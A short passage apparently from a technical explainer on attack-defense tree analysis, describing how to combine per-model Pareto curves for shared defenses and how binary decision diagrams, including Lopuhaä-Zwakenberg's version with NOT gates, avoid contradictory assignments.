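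An analyst can avoid the error by calculating a separate curve for each model, then combining the two curves and removing the options that others beat. With k shared defenses, this takes up to 2ᵏ calculations. A binary decision diagram often takes less work, and it avoids contradictory assignments because no path through it decides the same leaf twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's version also accepts formulas with NOT gates, so an analyst could use it for a defense that blocks one branch and opens another.
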